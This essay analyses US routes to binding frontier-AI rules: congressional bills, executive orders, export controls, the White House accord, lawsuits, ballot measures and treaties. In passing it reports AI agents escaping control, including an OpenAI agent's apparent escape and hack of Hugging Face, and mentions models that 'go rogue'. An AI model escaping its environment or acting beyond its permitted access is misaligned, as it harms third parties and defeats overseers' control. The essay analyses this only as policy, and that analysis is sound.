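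The draft's most far-reaching provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers will probably resist this provision more than any other part of the bill, since the limits could leave them behind foreign competitors that had none. OpenAI's leaders had just proposed limits of their own, but as standards for labs to agree on.

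Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. If he signed it after July 20, 2027, they would start under the next administration. Opponents would thus have time to hold out until friendlier regulators arrived, as the banks did with the 2023 capital proposal.

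### What happened when sponsors dropped preemption

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act had more Republican support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan on July 23 as a smaller successor to their Great American AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its requirements, which included independent audits and incident reports, depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It defined catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California's SB 53 (bill text, Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

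The July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

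Preemption of state laws is probably the hardest part of any deal. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but argued that its override of state laws made it worse than nothing. Many Democrats and safety groups agree with him about the override, while many Republicans see it as the main reason to pass a bill at all. A bill may therefore fall short of the 60 votes it needs in the Senate whether or not it includes preemption.

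### The veto points that remain

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. All three bills would then face the same veto points under different leaders.

| Veto point | Who decides in 2026 | Who decides from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, Rules Committee and floor | Republican majority | Democratic majority |
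| Senate committee and floor schedule | Republican majority | Democratic majority |
| Vote to end Senate debate | 60 senators, including some Democrats | 60 senators, including some Republicans |
| Signature or veto | President Trump | President Trump |
| Lawsuits | Federal judges | Federal judges |

Democrats will be able to get a bill through the House and a Senate committee without Republican help, but they will need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and many more to override a veto by Trump. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach while the president opposed regulation. His position may therefore matter more than the change of party control, as Baumgartner's study of lobbying would suggest.

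Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One measure would have required developers of advanced AI to disclose more, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

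Some of this delay happened without lobbying. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that members were busy with other work while news of escaped AI agents accumulated, and that the Senate was in recess until September 14. The telephone tax bill of 2000 failed for similar reasons.

Supporters of regulation have also divided their effort among many plans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on artificial superintelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. Brett Guthrie, the House Energy and Commerce chair, also said he supported one for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after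 the election, but the most likely bill, which John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, was far from agreed.

In October Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If he is right, people who want strict rules would have a reason to block the bill. The administration had started to intervene in releases by then, so there was already some federal control without a new law.

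### An order that lasted less than 15 months

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order covering frontier AI. It relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports regular but never finalized it.

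Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it and said it hindered innovation. He did not need a vote in Congress or a public comment period, and his signature ended the reporting requirement. If Congress had written the requirement into law, its opponents would have needed 60 senators to remove it.

For more than a year afterward, the administration's work on frontier AI rules consisted mainly of trying to override state laws. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June executive order then called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models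 up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require a license.

### Two models withdrawn under export law

Within two weeks, on June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which did not return until July 1. Rep. Lieu's office says the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems."

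Export law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company transfers sensitive technology abroad or to foreign citizens inside the United States. Congress wrote it to keep such technology from rivals, so it has no test for whether a product is safe to sell to Americans. But the department can act quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from the usual public comment period and from the usual right to challenge an agency in court. Willful violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

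The export law lets the government act against a model with military uses, but the government would have a weaker case against, for example, a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health. A developer could also argue that keeping a model from American users goes beyond what an export law allows. Because ordinary judicial review is mostly unavailable, Anthropic would probably have had to bring a constitutional claim or show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers. A lawsuit would almost certainly have lasted longer than 19 days.

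### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding."

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. At a meeting on October 15, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but one of its vice chairs will build a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts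 work with a 120-day clock*).

On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. The controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. By January 31 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also said they would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

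| Federal measure | Legally binding on companies? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release, under the June order | No | None |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 12 to July 1 | Yes | Fines and prison |
| Accord of September 29 | No | None |
| Safety team, outside auditor and plan for controls by December 31 | No | None |
| Internal standards and board review by January 31 | No | None |

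The companies' promise to hire auditors takes effect sooner than the Illinois audit requirement. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it a narrow assignment and still meet the hiring deadline.

State law could give some of these promises legal force. If a company writes its new controls into the safety plan that SB 53 requires it to publish, California's attorney general can fine it for failing to follow them.

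### Why the White House was faster, and the price of speed

Sixty-five days passed between the accord and the agreement on deadlines, while the FRONTIER Act had still not become law more than four months after its introduction. An executive agreement needs only the consent of the president and the companies, so a committee chair or a group of 41 senators cannot block it. The companies also had reasons to consent. In June they had seen what the government could do to a developer it was worried about, and a voluntary accord lets them argue that Congress need not legislate.

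Such an agreement can also contain only what the companies will accept. None of the six has agreed to strict liability for what its models do, or to let the government cap the growth of the models' abilities. The SAFE AI Act includes both provisions, which impose costs that a company would be unlikely to accept voluntarily. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed.

An agreement that one president can make is also easy to undo. Trump or his successor could disband the task force or revoke the June order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order. The export law would remain, but a later president could decline to use its power to pull a model from the market. Opponents of federal oversight also have fewer people to win over. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are major donors to Leading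 the Future. But the task force's public stance has not been lenient so far. In October, its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

The public also learns less from this process than it would from legislation. Congress publishes the text of its bills, and agencies normally publish draft rules and the comments they receive. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government has good reason to keep some details secret, since publishing a test for hacking ability could help hackers. But outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one, or whether the government applied the same test to every company.

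That matters because the government has treated companies differently. It compelled Anthropic to withdraw two models but asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic's models were already available. But the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over safety restrictions on military uses of its models, and Trump had earlier ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as The Hill reported.

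Courts have disagreed about the government's other actions in that dispute. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Neither ruling concerned the export controls. There is no evidence that the dispute led to those controls, but published criteria would make that possibility easier to rule out.

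### Licensing without a licensing law

The Lawfare article argues that the administration has in practice created a license for frontier models. The June order makes early access voluntary, but developers now know that the government can take a model off the market. Developers that have spent a fortune training a model are therefore unlikely to release it if officials have asked them to hold it back. OpenAI's response to the request about GPT-5.6 fits this argument. Hashim and colleagues likewise think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

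The administration says that companies take part by choice and that the order creates no license. It has resisted broad regulation because it worries about slowing AI development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. On this view, it is better to use security powers in targeted cases than to pass a law that makes every developer wait for approval. The government has forced the withdrawal of only two models, for less than three weeks, and American companies have kept releasing new ones.

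This defense is convincing for the many developers whose models raise no serious security concern, since they don't have to ask permission, but less so for the few companies at the frontier. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but a licensing law would normally specify what an applicant has to prove, how long the agency has to decide and where to appeal. Frontier developers now face some of the burden of a license without those protections, and the public has no assurance that the government will check the next model.

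### Chip controls and the defense bill

Supporters of binding rules can also try to attach them to a must-pass bill. In early December, members of Congress were considering adding stricter export controls on AI chips to the annual defense bill. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, most of them from Nvidia, so export controls limit who can build such models but don't make American developers behave more safely.

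The Commerce Department already restricts exports of the best chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 also requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. But a president can loosen such rules without Congress, as Trump did in December 2025 when he said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. A limit in the defense bill would bind him and his successors until Congress changed it.

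Congress had tried this a year earlier, when the Senate's 2025 defense bill included a requirement that chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the requirement, saying it would restrict competition for no benefit because American customers were not short of chips. Negotiators left it out of the final bill, along with the override of state AI laws that much of the industry wanted, which shows that they can block either side's proposals.

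Nvidia was politically weaker in December 2026. Members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at House and Senate hearings about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Even so, a December report in The Washington Sun was headlined *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Republican leaders rarely want to send a president of their own party a defense bill he might reject.

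But Congress can pass a defense bill over a president's veto. Trump vetoed the one for 2021, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Few members will vote against military pay and equipment over an unrelated dispute, so the defense bill is one of the few ways to pass a rule despite a president who opposes it.

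The three frontier AI bills came too late for the 2026 defense bill, because the SAFE AI Act's draft text appeared only as negotiators were finishing it. Committees usually begin drafting the next defense bill in the spring, when Democrats will chair them. The sponsors could then ask for testing requirements or emergency powers over models that threaten national security. Liability for harm to private companies would be harder to justify in a defense bill, and any committee that normally handles the subject could object.

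## Comparing the routes to binding AI rules

The tobacco bill of 1998, the climate bill of 2009 and California's SB 1047 each won a majority in at least one legislative chamber and then failed at a single veto point. After each defeat, supporters tried other routes, and opponents fought them there too. Rules that passed were also vulnerable. Banks contested the Volcker rule for years, and the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules days before most of them were due to apply.

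The industries behaved less alike. Cigarette makers opposed the 1998 bill together, but the largest one later supported FDA regulation, which Congress passed in 2009. Large companies were split over the climate bill from the start, but this made little difference in the Senate. Before 2008, almost every official who could have restrained derivatives dealers agreed with them. AI developers disagree about safety laws, and many also want Congress to override state laws. The Senate rules that make a federal safety law hard to pass also make an override hard to pass, which has protected the state laws.

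### Nine routes side by side

The table lists the routes from hardest to easiest for a small, well-funded group to block. The counts of veto points are approximate. "Ease of reversal" refers to formal repeal, and the last column covers other ways to weaken an existing rule, such as suing, delaying it or underfunding the agency that enforces it.

| Route | Veto points | Who holds them | If nobody acts | Legal force | Speed | Ease of reversal | Exposure after adoption |
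|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liability lawsuits | 3 per case | Trial judge, jury, appeals court | The case moves toward trial | Binds only the defendant | Slow: 4 years for the tobacco settlement | Hard: that settlement still applies | Low, unless legislators bar future suits |
| 2. EU law | 4 | Commission, Parliament, Council, EU court | No new law | Strong: fines of up to 3% of turnover for model developers | Slow: 3 years for the AI Act | Moderate: the Digital Omnibus took 8 months | Medium: the AI Office has few staff |
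| 3. State statutes | 6 | Two committees, two chambers, governor, courts | No state rule | Binding, but with small fines so far | Medium: 20 months from SB 1047 to SB 53 | Moderate: Colorado rewrote its law | Medium: Congress could override them |
| 4. Executive action | 2 | President, courts | No federal action | Limited to powers in existing law | Fast: days for the export controls on Anthropic | Very easy: Trump ended Biden's order in a day | High: a new president can stop enforcing it |
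| 5. Ballot initiatives | 3 | Petition signers, voters, courts | Existing law continues | Same as a state statute | Medium: 13 months from filing to vote in California | Hard: two-thirds of legislators under one California proposal | Medium: Congress could override them |
| 6. Agency rules | 3 | Agency heads, White House, courts | No rule | Strong, within the agency's authority | Slow: 41 months for the Volcker rule | Moderate: the 2024 power plant standards lasted 2 years | High: the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan |
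| 7. Must-pass bills | 5 | Negotiators, two chambers, president, courts | The bill passes without the rule | Strong and nationwide | Fast: 5 months for the 1998 curb on the CFTC | Hard: the 2000 swaps exemption lasted almost 10 years | Medium: opponents can still sue |
| 8. Ordinary federal statutes | 8 | Committees, both chambers, president, courts | State laws continue | Strong and nationwide | Slow: 11 years for FDA regulation of tobacco | Hard, though a spending bill removed the push-out rule | Medium: Dodd–Frank needed hundreds of agency rules |
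| 9. Treaties | 4 in the US | Other governments, president, Senate committee, 34 senators | Each country keeps its own rules | Binds members, often without penalties | Slow: at least 4 years for shipping emissions | Easy: the US has left the Paris Agreement twice | High: no country has fully applied the tobacco treaty's lobbying article |

How easy a route is to block depends on more than its number of veto points. Executive action has only two, but opponents can block it by persuading one person. Opponents of a state law have about six chances to stop it, but may then face a similar bill in another state.

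EU law ranks high because most Commission proposals pass. Even France, Germany and Italy together could not keep binding duties for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. EU law would rank lower if the comparison included the stage before a proposal, when a company can block a law by persuading only the Commission.

Governors removed the strictest provisions from the frontier AI bills in California and New York, yet three states passed laws within ten months. Supporters may find more legislators on their side in 2027. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections. That won't necessarily produce stricter laws, since a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

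An ordinary bill has to get through every stage at which it can be blocked. A provision attached to a must-pass bill avoids most of these stages, but negotiators can drop it without a vote, as they did with the override of state AI laws in 2025. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate and the consent of other countries.

The middle of the ranking is the least certain. Under a president who wanted strict AI rules, executive action and agency rules would move up, at least for four years. The routes that are hardest to block tend to produce narrower rules. A court can order one company to change its practices, but only Congress could do everything in the SAFE AI Act.

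### Lawsuits against AI developers

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general, most of them Republicans, sued OpenAI in eight courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how they coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. OpenAI would have to win or settle in all nine to remove the threat.

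Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed the other four with partner firms, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The group expects the new cases to join a proceeding that already combines many of its dozen earlier suits in California. Coordination saves plaintiffs money, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to defeat many claims before a single judge.

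The attorneys general could sue without a new law because states already ban deceptive business claims. But a company can reduce its exposure to such suits by promising less, just as a developer can limit its duties under SB 53 by publishing a modest safety plan. Most of the legal claims also concern what chatbots do to their users, such as encouraging suicide or delusions. Iowa's suit is closer to the subject of the frontier AI laws because it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

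Courts have decided little so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court ruled on who was responsible.

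In another Florida case, a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

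Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, considers lawsuits a poor way to govern AI development. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, so they set few precedents. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, and victims receive only about half of what defendants pay. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate victims when a customer commits fraud by phone.

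Ball objects to holding developers liable for misuse by their customers. He writes that a developer could and probably should be liable if its model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding strangers. OpenAI's agent did something comparable to Hugging Face 15 months after he wrote this. The other limits he describes would still apply in such a case. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, and a company could not pay more than it owns after a catastrophe.

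### Ballot initiatives

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Its sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed industry lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. A week later supporters filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's text, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. If enough people sign a petition to put a measure on the ballot, voters can make it law without the legislature or the governor.

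Few California initiatives pass. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians have submitted 2,152 since 1911. About 19 percent collected enough signatures, and voters approved 35 percent of the 401 that reached the ballot. That is about 140 approvals, or one for every 15 initiatives submitted. Voters who feel unsure tend to vote no, so opponents may only need to raise doubts.

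Sponsors of a new statute had to collect 546,651 valid signatures within six months to reach the 2026 ballot. CalMatters (2026) gives 874,641 for the chatbot measure, which matches the higher requirement for constitutional amendments. Several groups tried, and Wolffe, in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*, counted five pending AI initiatives in late 2025. The sponsor of one, which would have created an AI safety commission, withdrew it in February 2026, three weeks after the state cleared it for signature gathering, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

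OpenAI responded to the Common Sense measure with a rival measure that closely resembled a chatbot law Newsom had already signed. If California voters pass two conflicting measures, the one with more votes takes effect. A company can therefore respond to a strict initiative by proposing a milder one and campaigning for it.

OpenAI and kids' safety advocates merged their California ballot proposals in January 2026. The combined measure would have required companies to check users' ages and banned advertising targeted at children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). It dropped a ban on letting minors use chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also dropped families' right to sue, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. OpenAI planned to give at least $10 million to get the measure on the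 ballot, according to the same report.

Other child safety groups objected that the merged measure would exempt AI companies from stronger state laws and define harm too narrowly. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes one critic who worried about changing the measure later, which would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. An initiative can therefore make a weak rule as hard to change as a strong one.

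Meanwhile the legislature passed its own chatbot bill, which Newsom signed in September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported this law after opposing a similar bill in 2025 (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*). The threat of a ballot fight may have helped, since sponsors in California can withdraw an initiative if legislators offer them an acceptable law. But lawsuits and public anger over teenage suicides were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much the ballot threat contributed.

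Voters have been much more willing to restrict data centers. On November 3, they favored limits in 40 local contests. In 27 they approved a restriction or a statement of opposition, and in the other 13 they rejected a measure that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Bonatesta lists five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the 27 approvals. Nine of the 40 measures were only advisory.

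These results don't fit the usual pattern of voting no when in doubt. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that residents were worried about power bills, land use and local control, and they could see what a data center would change in their own town. Olson's theory also helps explain the difference, since the neighbors of a proposed site are few and each has a lot at stake. Towns where people had already organized were the most likely to hold a vote, so the results overstate opposition elsewhere.

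Local bans on data centers don't regulate AI models, and a developer can often build in another county. A state legislature could also override the bans, as many did with local smoking rules. In some towns, though, developers had to win the vote. Wilmington, Ohio, asked voters to rezone four areas for industrial use. When they refused, the land stayed residential, so the default outcome was no data center.

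### Agency rules and public comments

US agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule. Some scholars fear that companies will use this process for "information capture", submitting so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies.

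Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and removed most of the very short ones, along with form letters and attached reports, which left 2,664. They then used language models to find every source a comment cited, and compared comments of equal length. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let businesses capture regulators through information.

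The finding is based only on comments, so it doesn't account for private meetings like those that banks held with regulators over the Volcker rule. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to them. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. An engineer can describe how a model works without citing anything, and only the developer may know whether the description is right.

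Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on whether agencies change their plans in response to comments, but didn't measure this themselves. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to a comment came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention comments mainly to prepare for a lawsuit.

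For frontier AI, the more immediate obstacle is a lack of legal authority. Congress has never told an agency to regulate these models for safety, and after *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Loper Bright*, a court would probably closely scrutinize any agency's claim to that power under an older law. New York has given its Department of Financial Services some of this authority, so rulemaking may develop faster there than at the federal level.

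### International agreements

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require any government to do this. If the framework became a treaty, it would apply only to countries that joined, and 34 senators could keep the United States out. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so either government could greatly weaken the treaty by not joining.

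Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the much less demanding Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the White House accord, the Paris Call contains only what its signers were willing to accept.

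A weak agreement can lead to a strong one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol set them two years later. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, including those that voted no. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need every country's consent only once. But governments that expect other members to outvote them may refuse to join.

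### Changing what happens if nobody acts

Supporters of regulation can try to write laws under which delay hurts their opponents. In 1984 Congress passed a law that would ban burying untreated hazardous waste on set dates unless the EPA had issued treatment standards by then. Companies that produced such waste therefore had a reason to want the standards finished. Missing most Dodd–Frank deadlines had no such consequence. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would apply the 1984 approach to AI.

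An automatic consequence works only if legislators are willing to let it happen, and the EU wasn't: it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. A law is more likely to keep its deadline if it includes simple fallback rules that apply when the detailed ones aren't ready.

Sunset clauses can help or hurt supporters of regulation, depending on what expires. An expiry date makes a safety law easier to get rid of, but it also makes it easier to end an override of state laws, such as the one in the Great American AI Act. An expiring safety law may still be worth having if no permanent one can pass, and it makes legislators reconsider rules for a technology that changes quickly.

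Legislators can also write a rule now that takes effect only when a model reaches some capability or an incident occurs. Companies may fight such a rule less if they doubt it will ever apply to them, and Congress doesn't have to pass a new law during a crisis. For example, if a developer reports losing control of a model, the law could automatically suspend the model until an inspector finds the cause.

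The trigger is hard to define, since a narrow one can miss a serious incident, as SB 53's reporting threshold did with the Hugging Face hack. Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. Ball notes that many of them would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later stages of training, and that a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies too. He prefers to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. An automatic suspension would also give developers a reason not to report incidents, so the law would need whistleblower protections or inspections.

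A federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force lowers the risk of a bad bargain. If the federal rules turn out to be weak, or a later administration ignores them, California can still enforce its own. All three main frontier AI bills in Congress take this approach. But this approach loses support from companies and Republicans who mainly want one national set of rules.

Private rights to sue, which the SAFE AI Act would give to third parties, make enforcement harder to block because no single official can decide to drop every case. Businesses object that such rights invite weak claims, which businesses may settle to avoid legal costs. Legislators can reduce this problem by limiting suits to serious harms or capping damages, although a low cap may leave too little money to be won for anyone to sue.

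Supporters can also offer terms that divide the industry, as they did with the 2009 tobacco law, which Philip Morris backed. For AI, legislators could exempt small developers, recognize safety work that some companies already do, or give limited legal protection to companies that pass strict audits. A divided industry has less money to spend on blocking legislation. But a company that helps will want something in return. Congress left menthol cigarettes on sale in 2009, and the merged chatbot measure was milder than the one Common Sense Media first proposed.

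### The case for veto points

The veto points that stop new laws also protect existing ones, including the state AI laws that Congress failed to override in 2025. This argument is most persuasive to people who already like the law in question, because the veto points that protect California's SB 53 also protected the derivatives exemption of 2000, which Congress narrowed only after a financial crisis.

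Veto points can also give legislators time to fix a bad bill. Newsom's defenders say his veto of SB 1047 did this, while critics think it mainly deprived California of the bill's strictest provisions. Whether waiting is wise depends partly on how quickly the technology changes. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the Collingridge dilemma: governments can change a technology's course early on, before they know what it will do, but by the time they know, change has become expensive.

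The dilemma does not clearly favor regulating early or late. An early rule may be based on mistaken fears and will be hard to fix in a system with many veto points, while a late one may come after companies and their customers already depend on the unregulated product. Reporting requirements and outside audits are less exposed to these problems than detailed technical rules because they produce information that legislators can use later.

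The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it. He reasoned that companies care intensely about the rules, while the public has little reason to keep track of them. If he was right, a route with few veto points also makes it easier for industry to obtain rules that suit it. The White House accord is an obvious case to check, since six companies and a few officials settled its terms in private.

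But capture can also mean having no rules, and an industry that prefers this gains from every extra veto point. Capture is also hard to prove. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match an industry's wishes even if the industry has captured no one. Dividing enforcement among agencies, attorneys general and private plaintiffs offers some protection in either case, because an industry that wins over one still has to deal with the others.

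Ball worries mainly that interest groups other than technology companies would capture a central AI regulator. AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, which are among the best-organized groups in American politics. He thinks a general-purpose regulator would give them a "legal chokepoint" at which to slow AI down, for example by demanding that a licensed professional review its answers. He also says technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, so he considers capture by them less likely than many critics do.

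The risk is real for an agency with power over every use of AI. It is smaller for an agency limited to catastrophic risks from the largest developers, as most of the frontier AI bills propose, because a lawyers' association would struggle to argue that cheap legal advice is a catastrophic risk. Agencies sometimes expand their powers, though, so a narrow law would need clear limits to prevent that.

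Ball also doubts that government can administer AI rules. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Congress has underfunded even the export control bureau, whose mission both parties support. The EU's experience gives his view some support, because its AI Office was short of staff when it began enforcement.

He proposes instead that the government authorize several competing private bodies to set standards for frontier developers and check compliance. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better methods than a single agency would, and private bodies could pay higher salaries and draw on philanthropic money.

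Developers might also choose the most lenient private body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this and gives the government oversight of the private bodies, but that oversight would need some of the same expertise he thinks agencies lack. The proposal would also limit injured people's right to sue, and lawsuits are the route a small group of opponents finds hardest to block. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strict the private standards are. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also use independent verifiers, but neither would make participation voluntary for developers.
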